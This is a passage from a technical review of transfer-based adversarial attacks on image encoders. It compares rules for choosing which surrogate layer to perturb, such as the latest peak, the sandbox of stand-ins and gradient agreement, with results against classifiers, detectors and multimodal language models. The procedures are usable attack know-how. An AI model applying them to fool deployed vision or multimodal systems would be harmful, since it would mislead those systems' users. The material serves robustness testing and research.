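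| Captioning, CLIP | CIDEr score on COCO | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Segmentation, DINOv2 ViT-S | overlap with the correct regions | 0.42 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Depth estimation, DINOv2 ViT-B | error | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 |

The embedding attack was stronger for classification, and the attention attack was stronger for the three tasks that depend more on where things are. CIDEr measures agreement with human-written captions, and a higher depth error means more damage. The budget was 2 for classification and 8 for the other tasks, so only attacks within the same row can be compared. Which attack is stronger depends on the task, even though both act at the end of the encoder. Someone running a sweep that measures only one kind of feature could mistake this effect for an effect of depth.

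These attacks are far less effective when the target has a different encoder. Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on a transformer version of CLIP and tested them on three other models that match images with captions. Their combined attack prevented the correct caption from ranking first for 2.4% of images on ALBEF, 5.5% on TCL and 6.4% on a convolutional version of CLIP. Pulfer and colleagues also found that transfer between encoders was inconsistent, though somewhat more likely between different sizes of the same family. The cross-task results above therefore depend on shared weights and don't show that unrelated networks share late features.

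### When the target has retrained the shared layers

Fine-tuning can remove much of this advantage. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on three public encoders and tested them on versions of those encoders adapted to ImageNet in different ways. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, while full fine-tuning updates every weight. The table gives classification accuracy under attack on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

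| Encoder | Frozen | Adapted with LoRA | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

The attack is highly effective while the encoder keeps its original weights, but it loses most of its effect once all of them have changed. A tester should therefore find out, if possible, how the target's owner adapted the encoder, because a system that uses DINOv2 could fail on nearly every image or on fewer than 10%.

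*Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) instead targets the low-level layers of a pre-trained model. The attack raises their activations and uses added noise to help the perturbation carry over to fine-tuned versions. Across ten downstream tasks, it had much higher success rates than earlier methods. Low layers are a sensible choice if fine-tuning changes them less than late ones, because more of the disruption would then survive in the target. But the attack also differs from earlier methods in its loss and its use of noise, so it is unclear how much the choice of layer contributed to the higher success rates.

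A layer sweep could test this reasoning directly. The tester would attack each block of one public encoder and score the attacked images on a frozen copy, a LoRA copy and a fully fine-tuned copy, all trained for the same task. If the best depth depends on which weights survive fine-tuning, attacks on late blocks should be strongest against the frozen and LoRA copies, and the peak should move towards the input only for the fully fine-tuned copy.

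## Picking a layer without access to the target

A layer sweep normally finds the best layer by scoring perturbed images on the target. A tester who wants to know what an outsider could do to a secret system has to choose the layer before testing on the target. Most published selection rules use only measurements from the surrogate, while the sandbox method replaces the target with a public network.

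### The Intermediate Level Attack

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, introduced both an attack and a rule for choosing its layer. The attack improves on an adversarial example x' that some other attack, the baseline, has already produced. It looks for a new image x'' within the same budget, using two changes in the features of the attacked layer l:

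v = fₗ(x') − fₗ(x)

d = fₗ(x'') − fₗ(x)

The first change, v, stays fixed as the guide. The attack maximises v · d, which is the length of v times the projection of d onto v. At the clean image, d is zero but the gradient of v · d generally isn't, so the attack needs no random start.

The projection loss can favor a larger change even if its direction drifts somewhat from the guide's. Suppose the guide is (−1, 0, 1, 1). The change (−2, 0, 2, 2) has the same direction, a length of 3.5 and a score of 6. The change (−3, 2, 3, 1) has a cosine similarity of only 0.84 with the guide, but its length is 4.8 and it scores higher, at 7. Huang and colleagues reason that the baseline's direction is a useful hint about what transfers, but not the best possible direction. The budget limits the size of the change in pixels but not directly in features, so the change inside the network can still grow.

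The CIFAR-10 test used a budget of about 4, with 10 baseline steps followed by 10 projection steps. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, 20 steps of the basic iterative attack left DenseNet-121 with 45.8% accuracy. The projection attack on the best layer left it with 27.7%.

A second version of the loss, α‖d‖ / ‖v‖ + cos(d, v), uses α to set the balance between length and direction. With the best α, it lowered the targets' accuracy by about one point more than the projection loss did. The best α differed between models and took substantial tuning, so the projection loss is more practical for a tester who can't score attacks on the target.

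### The latest-peak rule

To choose a layer, the tester measures how much further the new attack moves the features than the baseline did. At any layer k, the disturbance ratio is

rₖ = ‖fₖ(x'') − fₖ(x)‖ / ‖fₖ(x') − fₖ(x)‖

The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the baseline attack on a set of images.
2. Run the projection attack separately on each candidate layer.
3. For each of these attacks, compute the average disturbance ratio at every layer and plot it against depth.
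4. Choose the latest attacked layer whose curve still has a peak.

Suppose an attack on layer 4 gives ratios of 1.1 at layer 3, 1.6 at layer 4 and 1.2 at layer 5. That curve peaks at layer 4. If the curves for attacks on layers 5 and 6 have no peak, the rule selects layer 4.

GoogLeNet has 13 candidate layers in these experiments, so 10 steps per layer and 10 for the baseline take 140 forward and backward passes per image. The rule removes the need for a target, but it saves almost no computation, because scoring the finished images on another network would add only 13 forward passes.

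The table compares the layer chosen by the rule with the layers that did the most damage to the targets. It also gives the extra accuracy, in percentage points, that the worst-affected target keeps when the tester follows the rule instead of attacking the most damaging layer. Each surrogate had the other three networks as targets. SENet-18 is a residual network that also learns how strongly to weight each channel. The momentum attack is the basic iterative attack with momentum, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change that makes the network assign the image to a wrong class.

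| Surrogate | Rule's layer | Best layer, momentum attack | Largest cost | Best layer, Carlini-Wagner | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| SENet-18 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | 9 | 3 | 1.3 | 7, 8 or 9 | 7.3 |

Layer 4 of ResNet-18 and SENet-18 is the third of four residual stages. In GoogLeNet, layer 3 is an early pooling layer and layer 9 is near the end of the network. With the momentum baseline, using layer 9 instead of layer 3 weakens the attack by 0.4 to 1.3 points. With Carlini-Wagner, the best layer depends on the target. DenseNet-121 keeps 58.3% accuracy when the attack uses layer 9 and 51.0% when it uses layer 8.

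That 7-point gap may be mostly chance. All the Carlini-Wagner accuracies are whole multiples of 1/96, which suggests that Huang and colleagues ran this test on only 96 images, so the gap would be seven images. The difference between two independent results on 96 images would have a standard error of about 7 points, although the true error is probably smaller because both layers were tested on the same images. Layer 8 also had the advantage of being the best of 13 layers on those images.

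The results with other baselines support the rule more strongly. Huang and colleagues also used the basic iterative attack, a single-step attack and DeepFool, which moves towards the nearest decision boundary. Together with the momentum attack, these give 48 combinations of baseline, surrogate and target, and following the rule never lost more than 1.3 points.

The selected layer can change with the baseline. With the single-step attack as the baseline, the rule selected layer 6, the class-score layer, for ResNet-18, while the best layer was 4, 5 or 6 depending on the target. A tester who changes the baseline should redraw the curves.

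Deciding which peak is the last also takes some judgement, because the rule doesn't set a minimum height. In the earlier *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) used the version of the loss with α and selected layer 7 for DenseNet-121, whereas the 2019 paper has layer 6. With the basic iterative baseline, the targets' accuracy was 0.8 to 1.4 points higher when the attack used layer 7 than when it used layer 6.

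Choosing a layer that is too late can weaken the attack much more than choosing one that is too early. In the 2018 results for GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 was left with 34.5% accuracy when the attack used layer 8, 35.2% with layer 9 and 58.2% with layer 10. The plain baseline left it with 55.9%, so moving from layer 9 to layer 10 removed the whole benefit of the attack. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and SENet-18 as the target, attacking one layer too late reduced the attack's effect by 15 points, while attacking one layer too early reduced it by 7. If it is unclear which of two peaks is the last real one, the earlier one is safer.

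All comparisons between the rule and the best layer use CIFAR-10 classifiers. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues attacked Conv4a in Inception-v3 and beat two other transfer attacks, but they report that result for the attack's optimal setting. It supports the projection attack but gives little evidence of how well the rule would have chosen a layer.

### Damage to the surrogate peaks later

The same experiments give direct evidence of a trade-off between damaging the surrogate and transferring to other models. Excluding Carlini-Wagner, for which several layers tie at 0% surrogate accuracy, the layer that did the most damage to the surrogate was deeper than the layer that transferred best in 47 of the 48 combinations, and was the same layer in the other.

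The 2018 paper gives the accuracy for every layer. This table uses ResNet-18 as the surrogate, SENet-18 as the target and the basic iterative attack as the baseline.

| Attacked layer | Accuracy left on ResNet-18 (%) | Accuracy left on SENet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 34.7 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 34.7 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 42.4 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 43.4 |
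| Baseline only | 3.3 | 44.4 |

Moving the attack from layer 4 to layer 5 does 1.9 points more damage to the surrogate but 15 points less to the target. Before layer 4, damage to both networks falls and rises together, so the trade-off in this experiment occurs only at the end of the network. Both networks classify the same images, so the trade-off doesn't show that late features are tied to a task.

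The gap between the layer that works best on the surrogate and the layer that transfers best depends partly on the loss. In the 2018 paper, the best layer for GoogLeNet as the surrogate was layer 9, which was also among the best for transfer. With the projection loss, the best layer on the surrogate moved to 11 or 12.

### Three factors behind the peak

Huang and colleagues explain which layer works best using three factors that change with depth. The first is how closely the guide matches a direction that fools many networks. They define the best transfer direction for an image as the perturbation that fools the most networks in a large set while staying within the budget. To estimate it, they computed a perturbation to fool all four of their CIFAR-10 networks. The angle between the feature change it caused and the one the baseline caused shrank with depth, so later layers provide a better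 guide.

To test this, they used the four-network perturbation itself as the guide. The attack improved substantially at early layers and hardly at all at late ones, which fits their explanation. But this guide was computed on the networks that served as targets, so it would have helped even if the angle were irrelevant. The angle also shrinks partly because of the experiment's design. CIFAR-10 networks have only ten class scores near the output, so any two perturbations that lower the same correct score will tend to look alike there.

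The second factor is linearity. Maximising a projection amounts to treating the network's curved decision boundary as flat and perpendicular to the guide. This approximation is more accurate at later layers because fewer non-linear steps follow them, and at the last layer the surrogate's boundary is flat.

The third factor is that this eventually becomes a disadvantage. Transfer depends on a boundary shared by many networks, which Huang and colleagues define as the majority vote of a large group. In the surrogate's last features, that shared boundary is probably more curved than the surrogate's own. An attack there fits the surrogate too closely.

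They tested the third factor on two versions of ResNet-18, each with three layers added near the end. Only one version had non-linear steps after the added layers. Attacks on late layers lost less strength in that version. Attacks on earlier layers became weaker in it, which fits the second factor. The experiment can't separate excessive linearity from the model-specific features that Inkawhich and colleagues proposed. Without non-linear steps, the added layers and the classification layer together form one weighted sum, so attacking any of them is close to attacking the class scores.

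The three factors also suggest why the rule is based on a peak. If the flat approximation matched the surrogate's boundary, the baseline would already have found the larger feature change. A peak shows that the feature change could still be increased, and choosing the latest peak keeps the approximation as accurate as possible. The 2018 paper instead argued that later layers dampen a disturbance, so the attack should leave as few layers as possible after the one it targets. That conflicts with the finding by Inkawhich and colleagues that networks amplify disturbances from early layers.

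Neither account explains why GoogLeNet has two best regions, since factors that change steadily with depth should produce only one. With the basic iterative baseline, accuracy on ResNet-18 was 58.3% for attacks on layer 2, 34.3% for layer 3, 44.4% for layer 4 and 34.5% for layer 8. Layer 3 is a pooling layer that takes the output of layer 2 and keeps the largest values. It has no trained weights, so it can't have learned more general features than layer 2, but attacking it lowered accuracy by 24 points more. This is a reason to include pooling layers among the candidates, and not to read every difference between layers as a difference in what the network has learned.

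### Where the standard deviation falls most

Lu and colleagues suggest choosing the layer where the dispersion attack most reduces the standard deviation of the feature map. The tester runs that attack on each candidate layer and compares the standard deviation before and after. With 100 steps on each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, this takes 1,300 passes per image. The method needs no labels or baseline attack.

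This is one of the few rules with any support outside classification. In the VGG-16 sweep against detectors and segmentation networks, the fall and the damage were both largest in the middle layers. Lu and colleagues then attacked a middle layer in two other surrogates, the end of the first group of modules in Inception-v3 and conv3.8.3 in ResNet-152, but did not publish the same comparison for either. In the three-layer sweep by Jia and colleagues, attacking conv3.8.3 did less damage to both detectors than attacking ResNet-152's last block.

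The rule also doesn't specify whether to measure the fall in absolute or relative terms. If one layer's standard deviation drops from 10 to 6 and another's from 2 to 0.5, the first has the larger absolute fall and the second the larger relative one. Feature scales vary between layers, so the two measures could select different depths.

The rule is untested with other losses. A tester could use the dispersion attack to choose the layer, then attack that layer with another loss, such as the cosine loss. This would work if the fall in standard deviation reflects something about the layer itself. The tester could instead choose the layer where the new loss changes most, but this seems unwise because raw distances aren't comparable between layers and a large change in the attack's own measure is weak evidence of transfer. The late-layer attacks of Inkawhich and colleagues, for example, strongly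 disrupted the surrogate but didn't transfer best.

A 2018 experiment by Huang and colleagues offers slight support for the first use. They attacked each of 256 channels in one ResNet-18 layer separately and tested the resulting images on GoogLeNet. Attacks on channels whose activations varied more across the dataset transferred better. However, the experiment measured variation between images, whereas dispersion is variation within one image's feature map, and it did not compare layers at different depths.

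### A sandbox of known networks

The sandbox method is a layer sweep with a stand-in for the target. The tester attacks every candidate layer of the surrogate, scores the images on another public network, and uses the winning layer against the secret target. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) chose layers for ResNet-50 by testing on DenseNet-121, and layers for DenseNet-121 by testing on ResNet-50. (It then extended the search to sets of layers.)

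This method assumes that different targets have the same best layer. Inkawhich et al. and Gao et al. saw similar curves, but these support the assumption only for convolutional classifiers, so the method is most reliable when the target resembles the networks in the sandbox.

The 2018 tables by Huang and colleagues allow a small comparison between the sandbox and the latest-peak rule, covering four surrogates, two baselines and three targets for each surrogate. With the sandbox, a tester chooses the layer on one target and uses it against another, and the chosen layer falls short of the best layer by at most 0.8 points of accuracy. (GoogLeNet's layers 3 and 9 tie on one stand-in, and choosing layer 9 there would raise this to 1.2.) The latest-peak rule falls short by at most 1.4 points. Both methods do well, and the sandbox does slightly better.

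A poor stand-in can lead an attacker to choose a weak layer. In Jia and colleagues' sweep of ResNet-152, the middle of the three layers was the most effective against Inception-v3 but the weakest against the detector RetinaNet. Including a public detector in the sandbox would have shown the difference. The sandbox should also include an adversarially trained network if the target might be one. Results on the stand-ins should not count towards the final score.

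### ILA++ and perturbation decay

Later attacks mostly kept the idea of a guide but changed how they compute it. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, use every step of the baseline instead of only its final result. Their method, known as ILA++, records the feature map aₜ and the surrogate's loss Lₜ at each step t, starting from the clean feature map a. It then finds weights w that predict the loss from the change in features, by minimising

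Σₜ ( w · (aₜ − a) − Lₜ )² + λ‖w‖²

The attack maximises w · (a' − a), where a' is the feature map of the new image. The term with λ keeps the weights small. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues let λ become infinitely large. w then points in the direction of the sum of the feature changes, each scaled to the same length and weighted by the loss at that step. If the baseline has only one step, the method reduces to the Intermediate Level Attack.

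With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of about 8, ILA++ had an average success rate of 60.4% on ten other ImageNet classifiers, compared with 56.5% for the original method and 25.3% for the baseline. ILA++ used the layer-selection procedure from the 2019 paper. In sweeps of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ILA++ and the original method worked best at the same layer, so a tester could choose the layer with the original method and then switch to ILA++. On a graphics processor, the two attacks took 2.336 and 2.340 seconds to perturb 100 images.

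Li and colleagues also found that guides from about 10 baseline steps transferred better than guides from 100, probably because a longer run fits the surrogate more closely. The disturbance ratio depends on the guide, so a tester who uses the latest-peak rule should keep the number of baseline steps fixed.

In 2023, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, removed the separate guide. They pointed out that the projection attack drifts away from its guide, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.90 in one VGG-19 experiment, and that this drift lowered the loss on the target. Their attack splits the surrogate at a chosen layer. If R is the part of the network after the split, the attack maximises

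L( R( a + (a' − a) / γ ), y )

The loss therefore responds to only a fraction 1/γ of the feature change. To raise the loss, the attack has to find a change that would be harmful even at that fraction of its size, and the finished image contains the full change. The method is closer to an output attack than to a pure feature-disruption attack, because it uses the surrogate's prediction and the correct label y.

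One attack splits ResNet-50 at the end of its second stage, though its paper doesn't describe a rule for choosing that layer. With a budget of 8, its average success rate on 13 ImageNet classifiers was 57.1%, compared with 47.0% for ILA++ on the same targets. The choice of layer mattered much less than in most sweeps. Every split from the first layer (53.1%) to the third block of the third stage gave more than 53%. A tester who can't find the best layer could use an attack like this one, which loses at most about 4 points anywhere in that range.

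The flat curve also makes it doubtful that this attack works mainly by reaching shared features. If the split came before the first layer, the formula would compute the loss on an image with a weakened perturbation, so the gradients would come from a point close to the clean image. Li and colleagues' analysis of ten pairs of VGG-19 networks fits this view, since they found that gradients from the less disturbed features were more alike between surrogate and target.

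### Layer choice in 2025 and 2026

Some recent attacks avoid the problem by assuming the attacker knows the target's encoder. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), for instance, attacks the features of a public backbone that the target is known to use.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, choose layers for a harder case. Their targets are multimodal language models, which take images and answer in text, and the attack aims to make the model describe a different picture. The surrogates are five encoders, including three versions of CLIP and one of DINOv2. The selection works as follows:

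1. Compute the pixel gradient that would bring the clean image's final features closer to those of the desired picture, averaged over all five encoders.
2. Compute the corresponding gradient for each intermediate layer, using the average of its patch features.
3. Rank the layers by the cosine similarity between their gradient and the first one.
4. Use the layers ranked first, third and fifth, alongside the final layers.

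This rule needs one gradient per candidate layer, whereas the other rules need a whole attack. Skipping ranks two and four helps avoid neighbouring layers with nearly the same features. The complete method took 109.3 seconds per image, 3.9 seconds more than the simpler attack it builds on. Wang and colleagues repeat the selection at the start of each of three stages, but they always compute the gradients from the clean image and the original picture, so the ranking should be the same each time, apart from any effect of random cropping.

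In a test on 100 pairs of images, removing this component lowered the average success rate on five multimodal models from 81.4% to 62.8%. On GPT-5.4 it fell from 69% to 36%. A drop that large is hard to explain by chance, but it isn't clear what Wang and colleagues removed. If they dropped all the intermediate layers, the result shows only that using such layers helps. In their other comparison, the layers ranked first, third and fifth did better than the top three. Neither result shows that the ranking beats a fixed set of middle layers or a random choice.

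The rule also seems to conflict with earlier findings about depth. It favours layers that agree with the final one, but Inkawhich and colleagues found that transfer declined once features agreed closely with the surrogate's output. Averaging the final gradient over five encoders may resolve the conflict, because a direction common to all five is less specific to any one of them. A tester with only one surrogate would not have this benefit.

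A tester could use the sharp rise in agreement that Inkawhich and colleagues observed to choose a layer, by training auxiliary classifiers at each depth and attacking the last layer before the rise. However, they noticed the pattern only after finding the best layers and didn't test it as a way to choose them. Training all those classifiers would also take a lot of compute.

### Choosing between the rules

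No published study has used one of these rules to choose a layer in a single surrogate and then tested that layer against both classifiers and other kinds of target. Lu and colleagues tested layer selection on detectors and segmentation networks, and Wang and colleagues tested it on models that output text, but neither tested it on classifiers. The evidence for the latest-peak rule and the sandbox comes only from classifiers.

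The sandbox is the most adaptable option because the tester can add a public network for each kind of target. The latest-peak rule is a sensible fallback when no suitable stand-in exists. It can also check the sandbox's choice with little extra work, because a sandbox sweep with the projection attack already produces the images the rule needs. If the two methods disagree by one or two layers, the CIFAR-10 results favour the earlier layer.

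| Rule | What the tester needs | Work per image | Targets in the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest peak | Surrogate and a baseline attack | One short attack per layer | CIFAR-10 classifiers | A layer just after the last peak can be far worse |
| Largest fall in standard deviation | Surrogate | One dispersion attack per layer | Detectors and segmentation networks | Tested with one surrogate and one loss |
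| Sandbox | Surrogate and public stand-ins | One attack per layer, plus scoring | ImageNet classifiers | The stand-in may differ from the target in task or training |
| Gradient agreement | Several encoders and a picture of the desired content | One gradient per layer | Multimodal language models | No comparison with fixed or random layers |

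## Checking whether the best depth carries over to another surrogate

Advice to attack "a middle layer" helps with a new surrogate only if the tester can tell which of its layers corresponds to the one that worked before. Layers can be matched by relative depth, meaning the layer's position as a fraction of the model's layers or blocks, or by the size of the feature map. These two methods can pick very different layers, because convolutional networks shrink their feature maps in a few steps and the number of layers between those steps varies widely from network to network. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 have the same four feature-map sizes in their residual stages, but the third stage has 6 blocks in ResNet-50 and 36 in ResNet-152, so the end of the second stage is 44% of the way through ResNet-50's blocks and only 22% of the way through ResNet-152's.

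### Reported layers by depth and feature-map size

The table lists layers that did best in a sweep or that researchers chose for their main experiments. Their positions and sizes come from the architectures, assuming input images 224 pixels wide (299 for Inception-v3).

| Surrogate and layer | Source | Targets or goal | Position | Relative depth | Feature map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, conv3.3 | Lu and colleagues | Detectors, segmentation | 7th of 13 convolutions | 54% | 56 × 56 |
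| VGG-16, third pooling layer | Zhang and colleagues | Other image domains | after the 7th of 13 | 54% | 28 × 28 |
| VGG-19, third pooling layer | Zhang and colleagues | Other image domains | after the 8th of 16 | 50% | 28 × 28 |
| ResNet-152, Conv3_8 | Zhang and colleagues | Other image domains | 11th of 50 blocks | 22% | 28 × 28 |
| DenseNet-169, second dense block | Zhang and colleagues | Other image domains | 18th of 82 dense layers | 22% | 28 × 28 |
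| ResNet-50, conv3_x | Zhao and colleagues | ImageNet classifiers, any error | ends at the 7th of 16 blocks | 44% | 28 × 28 |
| Inception-v3, Conv4a | Huang and colleagues | ImageNet classifiers, any error | 5th of 16 steps | 31% | 71 × 71 |
| DenseNet-121, third dense block | Inkawhich and colleagues | ImageNet classifiers, chosen class | 42nd of 58 dense layers | 72% | 14 × 14 |
| ResNet-50, block 12 | Inkawhich and colleagues | ImageNet classifiers, chosen class | 12th of 16 blocks | 75% | 14 × 14 |
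| VGG-19, conv5.2 | Inkawhich and colleagues | ImageNet classifiers, chosen class | 14th of 16 convolutions | 88% | 14 × 14 |

"The middle" of a network can mean different layers. Halfway through ResNet-152 is the 25th block, which has a 14 by 14 feature map. A tester who takes "middle" to mean half the blocks would therefore attack a layer well past Conv3_8, in a stage that Jia and colleagues never tried.

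Relative depth also depends on what the tester counts. Inception-v3 begins with five convolutions, followed by 11 modules that each contain several parallel branches. If each of these convolutions and modules counts as one step, Conv4a is the fifth of 16 steps, or 31% of the way through. If the tester instead counts every convolution along the longest path through the branches, Conv4a is the fifth of 47, or 11%.

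### Does feature-map size match layers better?

The four layers that Zhang and colleagues used have relative depths between 22% and 54%, but all output feature maps of 28 by 28. The conv3_x layer in ResNet-50, which Zhao and colleagues found best for cross-model transfer, also outputs maps of this size. For targeted attacks, the three best layers in the 2020 sweep by Inkawhich and colleagues all have feature maps of 14 by 14. Their relative depths are also fairly similar, at 72% to 88%.

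Feature-map size might matter because it sets how far apart neighbouring cells are in the image. In a 28 by 28 map they are 8 pixels apart, so disrupting all of them may take a pattern that repeats at roughly that scale. But cells with the same spacing can respond to areas of different sizes. A cell depends on a patch at most 44 pixels wide in VGG-16's third pooling layer, 155 pixels in ResNet-152's Conv3_8, and 255 pixels (wider than the image) at the end of DenseNet-169's second dense block.

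The agreement may also result partly from how researchers choose candidate layers. Zhang and colleagues compared shallow, middle and deep layers in each surrogate, so if they took the middle candidates from the ends of corresponding stages, the feature-map sizes had to match. Their choice was also a compromise, since the best layer in ResNet-152 changed with the image domain. These networks also have only a few feature-map sizes. The VGG-19 sweep by Inkawhich and colleagues started at the ninth convolution, so its layers had only two sizes, 28 by 28 and 14 by 14.

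Gao and colleagues' results for random wrong classes fit the pattern less well. The best layer has a 14 by 14 feature map in ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and a 17 by 17 map in Inception-v3, which is equivalent given that model's larger input. In DenseNet-121, however, the best layer has a 7 by 7 map.

Inception-v3's Conv4a is a clearer exception. Its cells are about 4 pixels apart, half the spacing of the 28 by 28 maps. Huang and colleagues attacked this layer with a budget of about 15 and reduced the accuracy of two other ImageNet networks, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, to 26.7% and 29.3%, compared with 50.2% and 54.6% under an output attack with random image transformations. Both targets belong to the surrogate's own family, for which the usual advice would be to attack a later layer. Other untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 don't all use the same map size either. Luo and colleagues chose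 Mixed5b, which has a 35 by 35 map, and their attack's success against normally trained networks dropped clearly only after Mixed6a, which has a 17 by 17 map.

On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, relative depth does slightly better. These are the layers from which Huang and colleagues' projection attack transferred best:

| Surrogate and baseline attack | Best layer | Relative depth | Feature map |
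|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basic iterative | end of the third stage | 75% | 8 × 8 |
| SENet-18, basic iterative | end of the third stage | 75% | 8 × 8 |
| DenseNet-121, basic iterative | just after the third dense block | 72% | 4 × 4 |
| GoogLeNet, basic iterative | pooling layer after the 2nd of 9 modules | 22% | 16 × 16 |
| GoogLeNet, DeepFool | 8th of 9 modules | 89% | 8 × 8 |

The best layers of the first three surrogates are at nearly the same relative depth. DenseNet-121's best layer is also at almost the same relative depth as in the 2020 ImageNet sweep, although the spacing between cells is 8 pixels here and 16 in that sweep. GoogLeNet's best layer isn't consistent in either relative depth or cell spacing, because changing the baseline attack moves it from near the start of the network to near the end.

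A sweep of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 with the same loss, images and targets would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the best layer in ResNet-50 is block 7, the end of its second stage. If feature-map size is what matters, the best layer in ResNet-152 should be near block 11. If relative depth matters, it should be near block 22. Until someone runs that sweep, it makes sense to test both positions in a new surrogate on stand-in targets.

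### Retraining the same architecture

The best layer can differ even between two models with the same architecture. In the sandbox search with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the best single layer of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 was block 12. The researchers then trained both networks on a subset of ImageNet with 15 broad classes, such as fish, each made up of several original classes, and repeated the greedy search. This time, the best single layer in ResNet-50 was block 14.

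This moves the best layer from 75% to 88% of the way through the network, and from a 14 by 14 map to a 7 by 7 one. The change could not have been predicted from relative depth or map size, because the architecture was the same. A tester who downloads a ResNet-50 trained on medical scans or satellite photographs should therefore not assume that the layer that worked best for the ImageNet model is still the best one.

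The evidence for the shift is weak. The researchers retrained the target as well as the surrogate, and the second search included a loss on the class scores at ten times its earlier weight. The original search used only 200 images, so blocks with similar results could change rank by chance. The researchers also reused the new layers for ResNet-50s trained on other subsets, without searching again, and judged that their results weren't very sensitive to such settings.

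The 2019 sweeps by Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the training data can have a much larger effect. With the same type of loss, the best dense layer in DenseNet-121 was the 58th on CIFAR-10 and arguably the 18th on ImageNet. Image size and the number of classes both changed between those experiments, so it isn't clear which changed the best layer.

### Adding noise to features

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* varied the layer in eight ImageNet surrogates, more than most studies of feature disruption, but its method adds noise at the chosen layer instead of computing a loss there. Let g be the surrogate's layers up to the chosen one and h the layers after it, so that the prediction is h(g(x')). At each step, the noise attack follows the gradient of

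L( h( g(x') + η ), y )

where η is fresh random noise with mean zero. A feature-disruption attack instead follows the gradient of

D( g(x'), g(x) )

where D is a loss such as distance or cosine similarity.

The noise attack still raises the loss on the surrogate's class scores, so its gradient passes through every layer. The noise makes the later layers respond slightly differently at each step, so the perturbation depends less on their exact behaviour. The earlier the noise is added, the more layers it affects. In a disruption attack, the layers after the chosen one contribute nothing to the gradient, and the choice of layer determines which features the attack changes. An early layer can therefore be a good place to add noise but a poor place to apply a disruption loss.

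The experiments used 1,000 images, a budget of 16 and 10 steps, and averaged the success rate over the other seven networks. The best positions were:

| Surrogate | Best position for noise |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-19, ResNeXt-50 | first layer |
| Swin-B/S3 | first block |
| PiT-B | early, at the start of a stage |
| ViT-B/16 | block 5 of 12, with little variation between blocks |
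| Visformer-S | start of the last stage |

The paper counts seven of the eight models as doing best at a shallow layer, but ViT-B/16 and Visformer-S can't both be among them. Six is a fairer count, based on the paper's own settings. Visformer-S reversed the usual pattern: its success rate averaged 74.2% with noise at the start of its last stage and 37.0% with noise at the start of its first.

Even these comparisons are uncertain, because each surrogate had one noise level for all its layers, although feature values differ in scale from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, the success rate was 61.9% with noise at the first convolution and 46.6% with noise after the pooling layer that follows. A single pooling step seems unlikely to make features 15 points less useful. A fairer sweep would scale the noise to the typical size of each layer's features.

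### Transformers as surrogates

Every layer of a standard vision transformer outputs the same number of tokens, though some other designs, including Swin and PiT, shrink the token grid. With a 224-pixel image, ViT-B/16 has a 14 by 14 grid of patch tokens after each of its 12 layers, so grid size can't identify a particular layer. Relative depth is therefore the obvious way to carry a choice of layer over to another surrogate.

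The best relative depth does seem to carry over between sizes of one design. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, tuned an earlier attack that maximises a feature distance at one fixed layer. It worked best at layer 8 of 12 in ViT-Small and ViT-Base and at layer 16 of 24 in ViT-Large, which is two thirds of the way through each model. They don't report results for the neighbouring layers, which might work nearly as well.

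The same paper provides strong evidence that depth doesn't carry over between training methods. Zheng and colleagues used three versions of ViT-Base, all pre-trained on ImageNet. MAE learns to reconstruct hidden patches, DINO learns without labels by matching the outputs of two networks, and AugReg learns from class labels. The targets were copies of each surrogate that had undergone further training on another dataset. For each layer, the attack minimised the average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed tokens:

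(1/T) Σₜ cos( fₗ(x)ₜ, fₗ(x')ₜ )

Here T is the number of tokens and fₗ(x)ₜ is token t at layer l. The printed update rule adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise the similarity, so an implementation needs to subtract it. With fully fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers as targets, attack success rose as the similarity fell, and the layers where similarity fell furthest were completely different for the three surrogates.

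The table lists those layers, then average success rates on ten datasets with a budget of 10. It compares Ban and Dong's attack on low layers, the distance attack on layer 8, and Zheng and colleagues' own attack, which chooses its layers for each image.

| Pre-training of ViT-Base | Layers with the lowest similarity | Low layers (%) | Layer 8 (%) | Layers chosen per image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
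| MAE | 1 to 3 | 94.7 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| DINO | 7 to 9 | 23.0 | 82.5 | 88.1 |
| AugReg | 11 and 12 | 34.4 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

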